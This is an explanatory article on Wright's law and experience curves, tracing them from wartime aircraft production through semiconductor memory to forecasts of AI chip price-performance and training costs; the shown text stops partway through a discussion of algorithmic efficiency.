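# Wright's law and experience curves in forecasting AI compute and costs

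## What Wright found about the cost of airplanes

Wright's law is the claim that the cost of making one unit of a product falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. If the fraction is 20%, the two-hundredth unit costs 20% less than the hundredth, and the four-hundredth costs 20% less than the two-hundredth. A line that plots cost against cumulative output is called an experience curve or, especially when the cost is labour, a learning curve. The law is named after Theodore Paul Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published the idea in 1936. Forecasters have since applied it well beyond aircraft, and some now use it to estimate the cost of AI chips and of training and running AI models. The usual alternative is Moore's law, which in its general form is the claim that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much anyone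 produces.

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of wartime bomber production, traces Wright's interest to the mass production of automobiles and the dream of a family airplane. Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967) dates the start of Wright's work to 1922, fourteen years before "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" appeared in an aeronautical journal. The paper's graphs plotted cost, or some component of cost, against the airplane's place in the production sequence. The resulting curve dropped steeply and then flattened on ordinary scales, and became a straight line on logarithmic scales.

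Wright collected data for years, but his sequence still covered fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. Mishina suspects that Wright had no strong view about the horizontal axis. Airplanes took so long to build, and customers ordered so few, that output per week or month meant little, so the sequence number was the practical thing to plot. Later readers took that axis, which Wright labelled only "N", as a measure of experience.

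Wright did not attribute the falling cost to experience alone. The paper's list of causes begins with learning, "the improvement in proficiency of a workman". It also includes fewer changes that might disconcert the workman, set-up time for machines and fixtures spread over more airplanes, and tooling and standard procedures that let a plant use less skilled labour. Spreading set-up time lowers the cost per airplane even if nobody gets better at the job. A fixture that takes 100 hours to prepare adds ten hours to each of ten airplanes, but only one hour to each of a hundred. Mishina points out that the list closely matches Adam Smith's 1776 explanation of productivity in a pin factory, which cited dexterity, less time lost between tasks, and machines. Smith attributed those gains to the scale of production, meaning pins per day, rather than to the total number of pins the factory had ever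 made.

### The formula

In symbols, Wright's law is

C = C₁·x^(−w)

where C is the cost of a unit, C₁ the cost of the first one, x the cumulative output and w the experience exponent, which sets how steeply cost falls. To see what a doubling does, put 2x in place of x. The new cost is C₁·(2x)^(−w), which equals 2^(−w) times the old one. The x has dropped out of the ratio, so going from 10 units to 20 cuts cost by the same fraction as going from 1,000 to 2,000. That fraction is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−w). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log C = log C₁ − w·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −w, and this is why Wright's graphs straightened out on logarithmic paper.

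Engineers usually name a curve by the share of cost that remains after a doubling, so a learning rate of 20% gives an "80% curve". Setting 2^(−w) = 0.8 gives w ≈ 0.32. Unit 10 then costs about 48% of unit 1, and unit 100 costs 100^(−0.32), or about 23%. Most of the saving comes early, because each halving of cost takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative output. At a steady rate of production, each doubling also takes longer than the last. A plant that makes 100 airplanes a year doubles its total in the second year, doubles it again over the next two years, and takes four more years for the doubling after that.

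The percentage depends on the mix of hand and machine work, because people speed up with practice more than machines do. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) links the 80% figure to airframe work being about three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machining. The usual curve was about 85% (w ≈ 0.23) where the two were equal, and about 90% (w ≈ 0.15) where machining was three-quarters of the work.

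### Unit cost and average cost

In this formula, C can mean either the cost of the Nth airplane or the average cost of the first N airplanes, and the two meanings give different results. If the first airplane costs 100 on an 80% curve, the second costs 80 when C is the cost of the Nth airplane. When C is the average, the first two airplanes cost an average of 80, or 160 together, so the second costs 60.

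| Airplane (N) | Unit reading: cost of the Nth | Unit reading: average of the first N | Average reading: cost of the Nth | Average reading: average of the first N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 48 | 63 | 33 | 48 |
| 100 | 23 | 33 | 15 | 23 |

Wright used the cumulative average, the average cost of all units built so far. Colasuonno and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) both attribute this form to his 1936 paper. GAO's cost-estimating guidance, *Cumulative Average Formulation*, gives an example of a 90% curve in which the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Those figures imply that units 11 to 20 cost an average of $80 each and units 21 to 40 an average of $72. Mishina describes Wright as wanting the cost of the Nth airplane. This is compatible with his using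 averages, because anyone with the averages can calculate the Nth cost by subtraction. The version based on the cost of each unit came later, from J. R. Crawford's work on aircraft production in the Second World War, and most modern statements of Wright's law follow it.

For large N the two readings have almost the same slope, so a forecaster who cares only about the learning rate can often ignore the difference. It matters a good deal for the first few dozen units, and the shorter of Wright's two series, with fewer than 40 airplanes, falls entirely within that range. One bad month also barely changes an average, so an average curve looks smoother than the production it summarises.

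Popular accounts disagree about how much Wright found costs fell per doubling, with some giving 20% and others 15%. The 20% figure is for direct labour, the hours people spend making parts and assembling the airplane. The 15% figure is usually given for the whole airplane, as in Investment Officer's *Technology and Wright's Law*. Wright did find that material and overhead costs also fell with quantity, and if material costs fell more slowly than labour, the total could be expected to as well. But according to Colasuonno, the slope of Wright's total-cost curve changed at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so 15% is at best a fair approximation for part of the curve. Most of the curve was also extrapolated, because the data stopped short of unit 150. Some of the confusion may come from differing figures for labour. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, put the typical fall in labour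 hours at 10 to 15%, well below the 20% implied by the 80% curve.

### Boeing's B-17

Mishina's study follows production of the B-17 heavy bomber at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle. Because it covers one product in one factory, it is probably as close to Wright's own setting as a large data set will get. In September 1941 the plant delivered five B-17s of the first mass-produced version, and each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour, about 71 years of one person's work. The plant delivered 362 bombers in March 1944, and by August of that year an airframe took 15,316 hours.

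Mishina first fitted the classical curve to the 40 months from September 1941 to December 1944, using only cumulative output to explain labour hours. The exponent was 0.472, which means that labour hours fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. The line accounted for about 92% of the variation in the logarithmic data. But the errors stayed above or below the line for long stretches, especially in 1944, which usually means that the equation leaves out something important.

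One candidate was scale, measured by monthly output. Cumulative output is the sum of monthly output, so the two rise together while production is growing, and it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. In the first 31 months at Plant No. 2, the correlation between them was 0.966. The B-17 data help separate them because production later shrank. Boeing began converting the plant to a newer bomber, the B-29, in the spring of 1944, and in December the plant delivered only 100 B-17s, at 21,357 hours each. Cumulative output was still rising, so under Wright's formula the hours per plane should have fallen, but they rose by almost 40%.

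When Mishina added the rate of output and the amount of capital per hour of labour to the equation, the exponent on cumulative output dropped from 0.472 to about 0.29, a reduction of roughly 18% per doubling of cumulative output. When Mishina also added the highest monthly output the plant had yet reached, the exponent on cumulative output fell to 0.052, with a standard error of 0.065, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exponent on record monthly output was 0.444. On this reading, the plant learned from having to produce at a faster rate than ever before and learned little from repeating rates it had already mastered.

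The history of the factory fits that reading better than the idea that individual workers became more skilled with practice. Skilled craftsmen had built the early B-17s, but the war took many of them into the forces or into supervisory jobs. The number of women at the plant rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944, so Boeing reached its best productivity with workers who had mostly been in a factory for a year or two. New equipment does not explain the gains either, because 96% of the wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942, in a plant that Boeing had laid out for 75 bombers a month. The design did not get simpler, since engineers made more than 1,500 changes, mostly to meet battlefield demands, and the airplane gained armament from batch to batch. But the time each airplane spent in the building fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to about half a month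 in 1944. Parts fitted better and needed less rework, the plant split assembly into smaller sections, and a growing planning staff made sure the right parts arrived on time. Mishina concludes that workers spent less of the day waiting and handling material, and that the knowledge lay more in the production system than in the people on the line.

These findings come from one plant, and almost all the evidence that separates the explanations comes from the last nine months of data. Mishina concedes that the upheaval of the B-29 conversion could have hidden continued learning. The study shows that a curve can fit a factory's costs closely even when cumulative output causes little of the fall in those costs, but it does not refute Wright's law. Labour is also only one part of cost. While hours per airframe fell by nearly 90%, the price the government paid per bomber fell by about 40%, from $242,200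 to $144,824.

### The Boston Consulting Group's experience curve

In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Bruce Henderson's management consultancy, broadened the learning curve. Henderson's team compared semiconductor prices from an industry association with the entire industry's accumulated volume. For some products, the inflation-adjusted price fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of volume, while for others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped steeply. BCG called the steady pattern the "experience curve" and extended it to the overall cost of almost any product. According to BCG, costs typically fall by 20 to 30% in real terms with each doubling.

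This claim differs from Wright's. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe his conjecture as applying to a given model of airplane from a given plant, and Wright assumed no major changes during construction. An industry's curve covers many firms, many factories and a product that engineers keep redesigning. Whatever made semiconductors cheaper in those years counts as "experience", including research in laboratories that never shipped a chip. The semiconductor evidence also consisted of prices, which include a profit margin as well as the cost of production. The products whose prices held steady and then fell sharply may well have been getting cheaper to make all along, with their makers keeping the savings as profit until competition forced prices down.

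Henderson acknowledged that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism, and compared it to gravitation in this respect. But he considered the effect beyond question, and so universal that its absence was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". This position is convenient for a consultant but scientifically awkward, because any industry whose costs fail to fall counts as badly managed instead of as a counterexample.

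The commercial advice that followed was to seize market share early, because the firm with the largest share accumulates output fastest, gets the lowest costs and so keeps its lead. This works only if experience stays within the firm that gained it. Henderson published curves for individual companies, using records from General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers that antitrust litigation had made public. Industry-wide curves cannot show whether experience stays within a firm, because they would look the same if every firm learned immediately from all the others, in which case the leader's larger total output would give it no cost advantage.

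## Does output or time predict falling costs?

Henderson believed that almost every product has an experience curve. Checking this takes data on many products, and also a rival rule, because anything that gets cheaper while people go on making it will trace a downward line against cumulative output. The natural rival is the general form of Moore's law, which in symbols is

C = A·e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, A the cost at the start and m the rate of decline. (Gordon Moore's original observation, from 1965, concerned the number of components on a chip.) If m is 0.1, cost falls by about 9.5% every year.

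### A test on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made the first statistically rigorous comparison of the two laws and four others. They collected every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both annual output and inflation-adjusted cost or price. The series covered 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer, and ran for 10 to 39 years.

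| Law | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative output |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative output up to the previous year |
| Goddard | This year's output (economies of scale) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's output and earlier cumulative output |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative output |

The team tested the laws by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting rule to past data as if the later data were unknown. They picked a year, fitted each law to the data before it, and forecast every later year in the series, then repeated this from the next starting year. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so a forecast of double the actual cost counts the same as a forecast of half.

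Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The difference appeared mainly in long-range forecasts, and even there it was only at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Goddard's law did worse than the others at short range, which suggests that cumulative output has some predictive value that annual output lacks. But it was not much worse, so economies of scale probably explain much of the fall in costs. Long drops in output, like the informative one at Boeing's B-17 plant, would have helped separate the effects of cumulative and annual output, but the database had few of them.

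Nordhaus's law, which combines Wright's and Moore's, fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors in its forecasts. This usually indicates overfitting, where a formula is flexible enough to fit the noise in its data. Nagy and colleagues dropped the law from their final comparison.

For the five remaining laws, the square root of the logarithmic error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. If it starts at 0.175, it reaches 0.425 after ten years, which gives a logarithmic error of 0.18. The logarithms appear to be base 10, so a typical ten-year forecast is wrong by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5. At 20 years the factor is nearly 3. The paper describes the growth as 2.5% a year, which is easy to misread as a 25% error after ten years.

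Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast under any of the laws. Knowing how erratic a product's costs have been therefore helps a forecaster more than choosing correctly between Wright's law and Moore's law.

Hindcasts also give Wright's law an advantage it lacks in practice, because the forecaster already knows how much the industry went on to produce. Someone using Wright's law to forecast the cost of solar panels in ten years has to forecast output first, and any error in that forecast carries over into the cost forecast. Moore's law avoids this source of error because it predicts cost from time alone.

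### Why the two laws nearly tie

Sahal explained the near tie in 1979, long before anyone had the data to check it. Suppose that cost follows Moore's law and that cumulative output also grows exponentially, at rate g:

x = B·e^(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(x/B)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

C = A·(x/B)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. An industry whose costs fall by a steady percentage and whose output grows by a steady percentage will obey both laws exactly, and its cost data cannot favour either one. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every series, and that the measured w clustered tightly around m/g.

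In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern in 51 products, mostly from the same database. The table below shows some of their estimates, and its last column is calculated from w.

| Product | m | g | m/g | Measured w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
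| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 0.020 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

Milk has a learning rate of 83% because its cumulative output grew slowly, not because dairy farmers learn faster than chip makers. Its measure of cost improved by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1%, and the learning rate is calculated from the ratio of the two. At that pace, cumulative output takes about a century to double, so the 83% fall in cost per doubling is an extrapolation beyond the 78 years of data.

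Cumulative output looks smooth even when annual output does not, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues calculated that the variance of growth in cumulative output is roughly tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in annual output. For an industry growing at g = 10% a year, that is about 5%. Using cumulative output therefore removes most of the variation that might have distinguished Wright's law from Moore's.

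Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of output changes. For solar panels, using the values in the table, both laws predict that the price will fall by 70% in ten years if output keeps growing as before. If cumulative output starts growing twice as fast, Wright's law predicts a fall of 91%, while Moore's law still predicts 70%. If annual output stops growing, cumulative output only quadruples in the decade, and Wright's law predicts a fall of 42%.

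The evidence on such cases is mixed. Information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which led Nagy and colleagues to suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse than Wright's over longer horizons. But Magee and colleagues (2016) looked at fields where experience, which they measured by annual patents, had not grown exponentially, and found that costs still fell exponentially, as Moore's law predicts.

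### How wide the errors are

A single forecast line hides how uncertain the forecast is. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond showed that forecast errors under Moore's law fall onto one common distribution for many different technologies, once the errors are put on a common scale. A forecaster can then attach odds to a forecast even for a product with a short history. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law. In the simplest case, when output grows steadily, the variance of the error in log cost is the same for both laws:

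σ²·(h + h²/n)

Here σ is the size of the yearly shocks to cost, h the number of years ahead, and n the number of yearly changes in the data. The h term comes from future shocks accumulating. The h²/n term comes from estimating the slope on limited data, and it soon becomes the larger term when the history is short. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 12.5 with 40 years of data and 30 with five.

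Shocks in one year also tend to persist into the next, which raises the variance by more than a third. With that correction, the formula's 95% range for the ten-year fall in solar panel prices is about 3% to 91%, around the central figure of 70%. The range for Moore's law is slightly wider because its residual yearly shocks are slightly larger (0.153 against 0.145). In the hindcasts across all 51 products, Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate. The larger data sets do not support Alberth's 2008 finding that experience curves were vastly better than a time trend.

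These calculations assume that the forecaster has counted the right output, but it is often unclear which output to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) forecasts the cost of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Even with the learning rate held fixed, its forecasts differed materially depending on whether experience was shared across variants, regions and components. Suppose an industry has built 100 units of capacity, one of them of a new design, and then builds one more of that design. If only experience with the new design counts, the relevant total has doubled, and at a learning rate of 20% the design's cost should fall by 20%. If experience with all designs counts, the total has grown by 1%, and the cost should fall by about 0.3%.

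The published series also overrepresent products whose costs fell. Most come from researchers studying experience curves, who had reason to pick such products. Clancy points out in *How useful are learning curves, really?* that products tend to disappear before anyone plots their costs if they never get cheap enough to sell widely.

### When falling prices drive output

Wright's law is often read as saying that making more of something makes it cheaper. But people buy more of a thing when its price falls, so the data would look much the same if the causation ran the other way.

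Suppose nobody learns anything from production. Cost falls at rate m for outside reasons, such as university research or better materials from another industry, and sellers pass the saving on in full. Buyers respond with a demand elasticity of ε, meaning that a 1% cut in price raises the amount they buy by about ε%. Annual output then grows at rate εm, and before long cumulative output grows at the same rate. By Sahal's formula,

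w = m/g = m/(εm) = 1/ε

Because the rate of progress cancels out, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative output on logarithmic scales will find a straight line whose slope measures only how buyers respond to prices. Clancy gives an example in which prices fall 20% every two years and each cut doubles demand. This makes the elasticity ε about 3.1 and the exponent w about 0.32, which gives Wright's 80% curve without any learning. The slope is also an odd measure of learning because it gets steeper the less buyers respond. An elasticity of 2 gives an apparent learning rate of 29%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 50%.

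The economist William Nordhaus put the general case in a 2014 paper on "the perils of the learning model". In his version some learning does take place, with a true exponent b. Cost also falls at rate a for outside reasons, and demand grows at rate d even when prices stand still, because of rising incomes or population. The exponent that an analyst measures is then

w = (a + b·d)/(ε·a + d)

If there is no outside progress (a = 0), the measured exponent w equals the true exponent b. Any outside progress makes w too high, provided b·ε is below 1, which steady growth in the model requires. For example, if a is 0.05, d is 0.10, ε is 1 and b is 0.1, then w is 0.4. A government relying on that measured exponent would expect costs to fall by 24% if it subsidised enough production to double cumulative output, but learning would reduce them by only 7%.

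In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Thompson (2012) accepts that the link between cost and output is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence to attribute it to organisational learning. In his simulations, costs depended only on time and random disturbances, yet ordinary regressions still showed an effect of experience.

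In most data, time and cumulative output rise together so closely that a regression including both gives useless estimates of their separate effects. When Nordhaus added a time trend, some experience exponents changed by a factor of more than ten. The same problem probably explains why Nordhaus's law, which combines time and output, forecast so badly in the 2013 test.

A forecaster can extrapolate falling costs without knowing whether growing output or outside progress causes them, as long as buyers' behavior and outside progress continue as before. The cause matters a great deal to anyone who plans to lower costs by ordering more.

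### Wartime production as an experiment

The best reply to Nordhaus and Thompson is Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), which studies military production in the Second World War. The wartime setting helps with both problems. First, the armed forces bought what the fighting required rather than what had become cheap. In 1940, price was one of the authorities' twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 they had only three criteria, led by speed of delivery, and price was not among them. Second, military orders rose sharply, levelled off and fell, so output did not simply rise with time. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car went from nothing in May 1943 to 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring, while hours per vehicle kept falling more or less throughout.

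The three authors assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or product-plant pairs, mostly aircraft, with some ships and vehicles. The second has the unit cost of 523 military products at two dates, early and late in the war, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has ten price indices for contracts across the War Department. The correlation between time and (log) cumulative output ranged from 59% to 86%, which is high but lower than in the chemical industry, where such correlations are all above 90%.

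In the labour data, costs fell by 6.6% a month on average while cumulative output grew by 20.1% a month. The estimated exponent on cumulative output was 0.217, so experience accounts for 0.217 × 20.1, or about 4.4 points of the 6.6. The time trend accounts for the other 2.2, a third of the total. The same division for all three data sets gives:

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling, with a time trend included | Share due to experience | Share due to time trend |
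|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. On this evidence, the strongest form of the criticism is wrong, since experience curves do not merely reflect cheaper goods selling better. But a curve fitted without a time trend overstates how much extra orders will reduce costs, perhaps by half or more. Monthly output had almost no effect after the researchers allowed for time and cumulative output, so Mishina's result for the B-17 did not hold in the wider data.

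Exponents for individual products varied widely around the averages, from steep declines to slight increases, partly because many of the series are short. Contract prices for the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, rose during the war, and the authors left that branch out of the main estimate. The contract-price result is also the weakest of the three. When the authors let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margins of error were too wide to rule out the original estimate. They also had to guess how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, but the time trend's share stayed below about 70% under any guess they found plausible.

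The study does not identify what "experience" consists of. Workers may have become faster, managers may have reorganised the line, or firms may have done more research on the products they made in the largest quantities. All of these would increase with cumulative output, and no monthly research figures exist for individual products. The designs were also largely fixed, whereas most products to which people now apply Wright's law are redesigned repeatedly.

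Studies of single plants show in more detail how production experience lowers costs. Clancy describes work by Levitt, List and Syverson, who followed a car factory through its first year after a major redesign. Defects fell in a straight line against cumulative output on logarithmic scales, although the factory introduced no major new technology that year. In one case, staff traced a badly fitting part to variation in a moulded component and fixed it by adjusting the plastic. A second shift started midway through the year after a week's training, and its defect rate on the first full day matched that of the experienced shift because the knowledge was by then in the factory's procedures.

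Even in wartime, a plant's productivity affected how many orders it received. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied 61 American aircraft plants and found that those with the most cumulative output by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. Officials chose bombers over fighters for military reasons, but they gave the bomber orders to plants they expected to deliver. Ilzetzki therefore used only the part of each production line's orders that moved with national output of the same broad type of aircraft at other plants. An extra 1% of demand still raised productivity by about a third of a percent. His method could not separate the effects of cumulative and current output because the two were too closely correlated.

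The same order raised productivity over the following year by 60% to 100% more in plants already running near capacity than in plants with room to spare. The busy plants sent work out to subcontractors, held down absenteeism, and seem to have replaced near-handmade assembly with production lines sooner.

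## AI chips and the cost of training

Chip makers replace their designs every few years, while the wartime factories mostly built fixed ones, so it is harder to know what chip makers' experience curves measure. The most detailed evidence comes from DRAM, the main working memory of computers. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) tracked seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms. Each generation stored four times as many bits per chip as the previous one.

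### Memory chips

Chip makers' costs fall with experience mainly because fewer of their chips are faulty. Early in a product's life, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty, but that share can later fall below 10%. If a factory spends the same amount on each batch, going from 10 good chips in every 100 to 90 cuts the cost of a good chip by 89%.

Irwin and Klenow found that cost fell by 20% on average with each doubling of experience, with estimates from 10% to 27% depending on the type of chip. The commonly cited figure at the time was 28%. They traced it to a 1983 government report, which had taken it from a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce. The Commerce study had simply compared average prices with total output.

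Their data also bear on Henderson's advice to seize market share early. A firm learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad. But a firm's rivals had together usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so most of its experience came from them. Little of the knowledge carried over to the next product. Experience with one generation gave firms a meaningful advantage in the next in only two of seven cases, and seven newcomers entered the market with the 64K chip while five established firms left. A lead in one generation was therefore useful for little longer than the three to five years that the product lasted.

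The DRAM series used by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues spans several chip generations and has a much higher learning rate of 38%. Most of the difference probably comes from the jumps between generations, when a new design puts more memory on a chip. Practice in making the old chip contributes little to those jumps. Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* attributes progress in microprocessors to the repeated adoption of better manufacturing equipment from outside suppliers. For the chip maker, this would count as outside progress in Nordhaus's equation. Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that even learning within a factory came from deliberate work to raise the share of good chips, and was not a by-product of volume.

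Estimates for individual chips can also change sharply with the regression used. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18%, but the rate for the 1M chip fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19% to 32%. Time and cumulative output had again risen too closely together for a regression to separate their effects reliably.

### Price is not cost

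Memory firms did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow had to infer them from prices. They used a standard model of competition between a few firms, in which

c = P·(1 − s/ε)

Here P is the market price, s is the firm's market share, and ε is the elasticity of demand, which they set at 1.8. c is the cost of making one more chip, less the future savings from the extra experience. If c stays at 100, a monopolist charges 225, while 18 firms of equal size charge 103, so the price falls by 54% without any learning. A new generation of memory typically starts with one producer and attracts many, so growing competition can look like learning in a curve fitted to prices alone.

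Prices can also rise when costs do not. After a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chip makers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the effect on two generations of chips was equivalent to a 25% increase in Japanese producers' costs, although the chips had become no harder to make. Memory prices rose steeply again from late 2025, when orders for AI data centres exceeded supply. Wright's law cannot predict these increases, because it relates cost to cumulative output, which never falls, while a shortage mainly raises sellers' margins.

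### What a dollar buys in AI chips

The same caution applies to AI chips, because the best public figures are again prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so the price of a given computing speed fell by about 33% a year. Most of the spending went to Nvidia, so the figures include its large profit margin. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

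Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It improved much less within a generation. Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a drop of about 18% after inflation. The number sold (counting the similar H200) rose nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the price fell by roughly 8% per doubling. Nvidia's costs may have fallen faster than its prices, but most of buyers' gains came from new designs.

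Output has grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. As an illustration, these figures can be turned into an experience curve with Sahal's formula, w = m/g:

m = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40

g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

w ≈ 0.40/0.92 ≈ 0.44

This is a learning rate of about 26%, close to the figures for DRAM and solar panels. If growth in cumulative output slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict about 19% more performance per dollar each year, while the time trend would still predict 49%. After five years, a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computing speed as today under Wright's law, and 7.3 times as much under the time trend.

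The calculation has two weaknesses. The price series ends in 2025, while the sales series starts a year later and runs into 2026. The calculation also uses quarterly sales instead of cumulative output, which grows faster than sales for some time after a boom like that of 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly figures allow a more careful estimate. Counting only chips sold since the start of 2023, cumulative computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and performance per dollar grew 2.6-fold. That makes w about 0.34 and the learning rate 21%. Including older chips would reduce the growth in cumulative output and raise the learning rate somewhat.

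Neither version describes a straight line. In the first half of 2024, price-performance improved by about 7% per doubling of cumulative computing power, in the sense that a unit of computing speed became 7% cheaper. Over the next 18 months the figure was 27%. The timing also fits Wright's law badly, since output grew fastest in 2023, when price-performance hardly moved. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers start designing a chip years before it sells, and a shortage of H100s would have let Nvidia keep prices up. Still, a plain time trend does surprisingly well over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, a chip launched in 2016. Over nine years that is also about 49% a year, even though the industry was tiny for much of that time. (Two chips are not much of a sample, of course.)

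### When better chips count as more output

A deeper problem with the curve above is that it counts output in computing power. Suppose an industry sells the same number of chips every year at the same price, while research elsewhere makes each year's chips 40% faster. Performance per dollar then rises by 40% a year. The computing power sold also rises by 40% a year, and before long so does the cumulative total. Then m = g, so w = 1, and the industry appears to have a learning rate of 50% even though its annual chip production has not grown.

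Better chips have moved both axes of the graph. If the performance of each chip grows at rate q and the number of chips sold grows at rate n, with the price per chip constant, then

w = q/(q + n)

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever made the chips better. The learning rate must then come out somewhere between 0 and 50%, which is where most people expect to find it. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of an Epoch AI study, gives growth of 2.5-fold a year in the performance of leading AI supercomputers and 1.6-fold in the number of chips they contain. At constant chip prices those two numbers alone would produce a learning rate of about 29%.

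If we counted chips, the imaginary industry's cumulative output would double more and more slowly while its performance per dollar kept rising at the same rate. The line on logarithmic paper would bend ever more steeply downward, and an analyst would see that something other than production was causing the improvement. But chips are not a constant unit either, since a Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon where an H100 has one. Counting dollars spent instead of computing power raises the learning rate from 21% to 26%, because on Epoch AI's figures, cumulative spending since 2023 grew ninefold while cumulative computing power grew 17-fold.

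The choice of unit also affects forecasts. Anyone who projects cumulative computing power has to assume how much better future chips will be, which is what the experience curve was supposed to predict. A forecast based on the number of chips or the area of silicon avoids this circularity.

### The largest models and a fixed capability

The largest AI models have become more expensive to train even as chips have become more cost-effective, because developers have increased the size of training runs faster than chips have improved. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to create a model, has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. These figures roughly fit the trend in chips, since five times as much computation on hardware that is 1.49 times as cost-effective costs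 about 3.4 times as much. Total computing spending has also risen at the company level. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

None of this contradicts Wright's law, because the largest training run of 2026 is a different product from the largest run of 2020, much as a B-29 was from a B-17. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability is closer to a unit cost. That cost falls because hardware gets cheaper and because better methods need less computation for the same result, a saving known as algorithmic efficiency.

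Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the second effect. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k·ln F + b

where k is the benefit of using more computation and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in one generation share much the same training recipe. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose at the frontier. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

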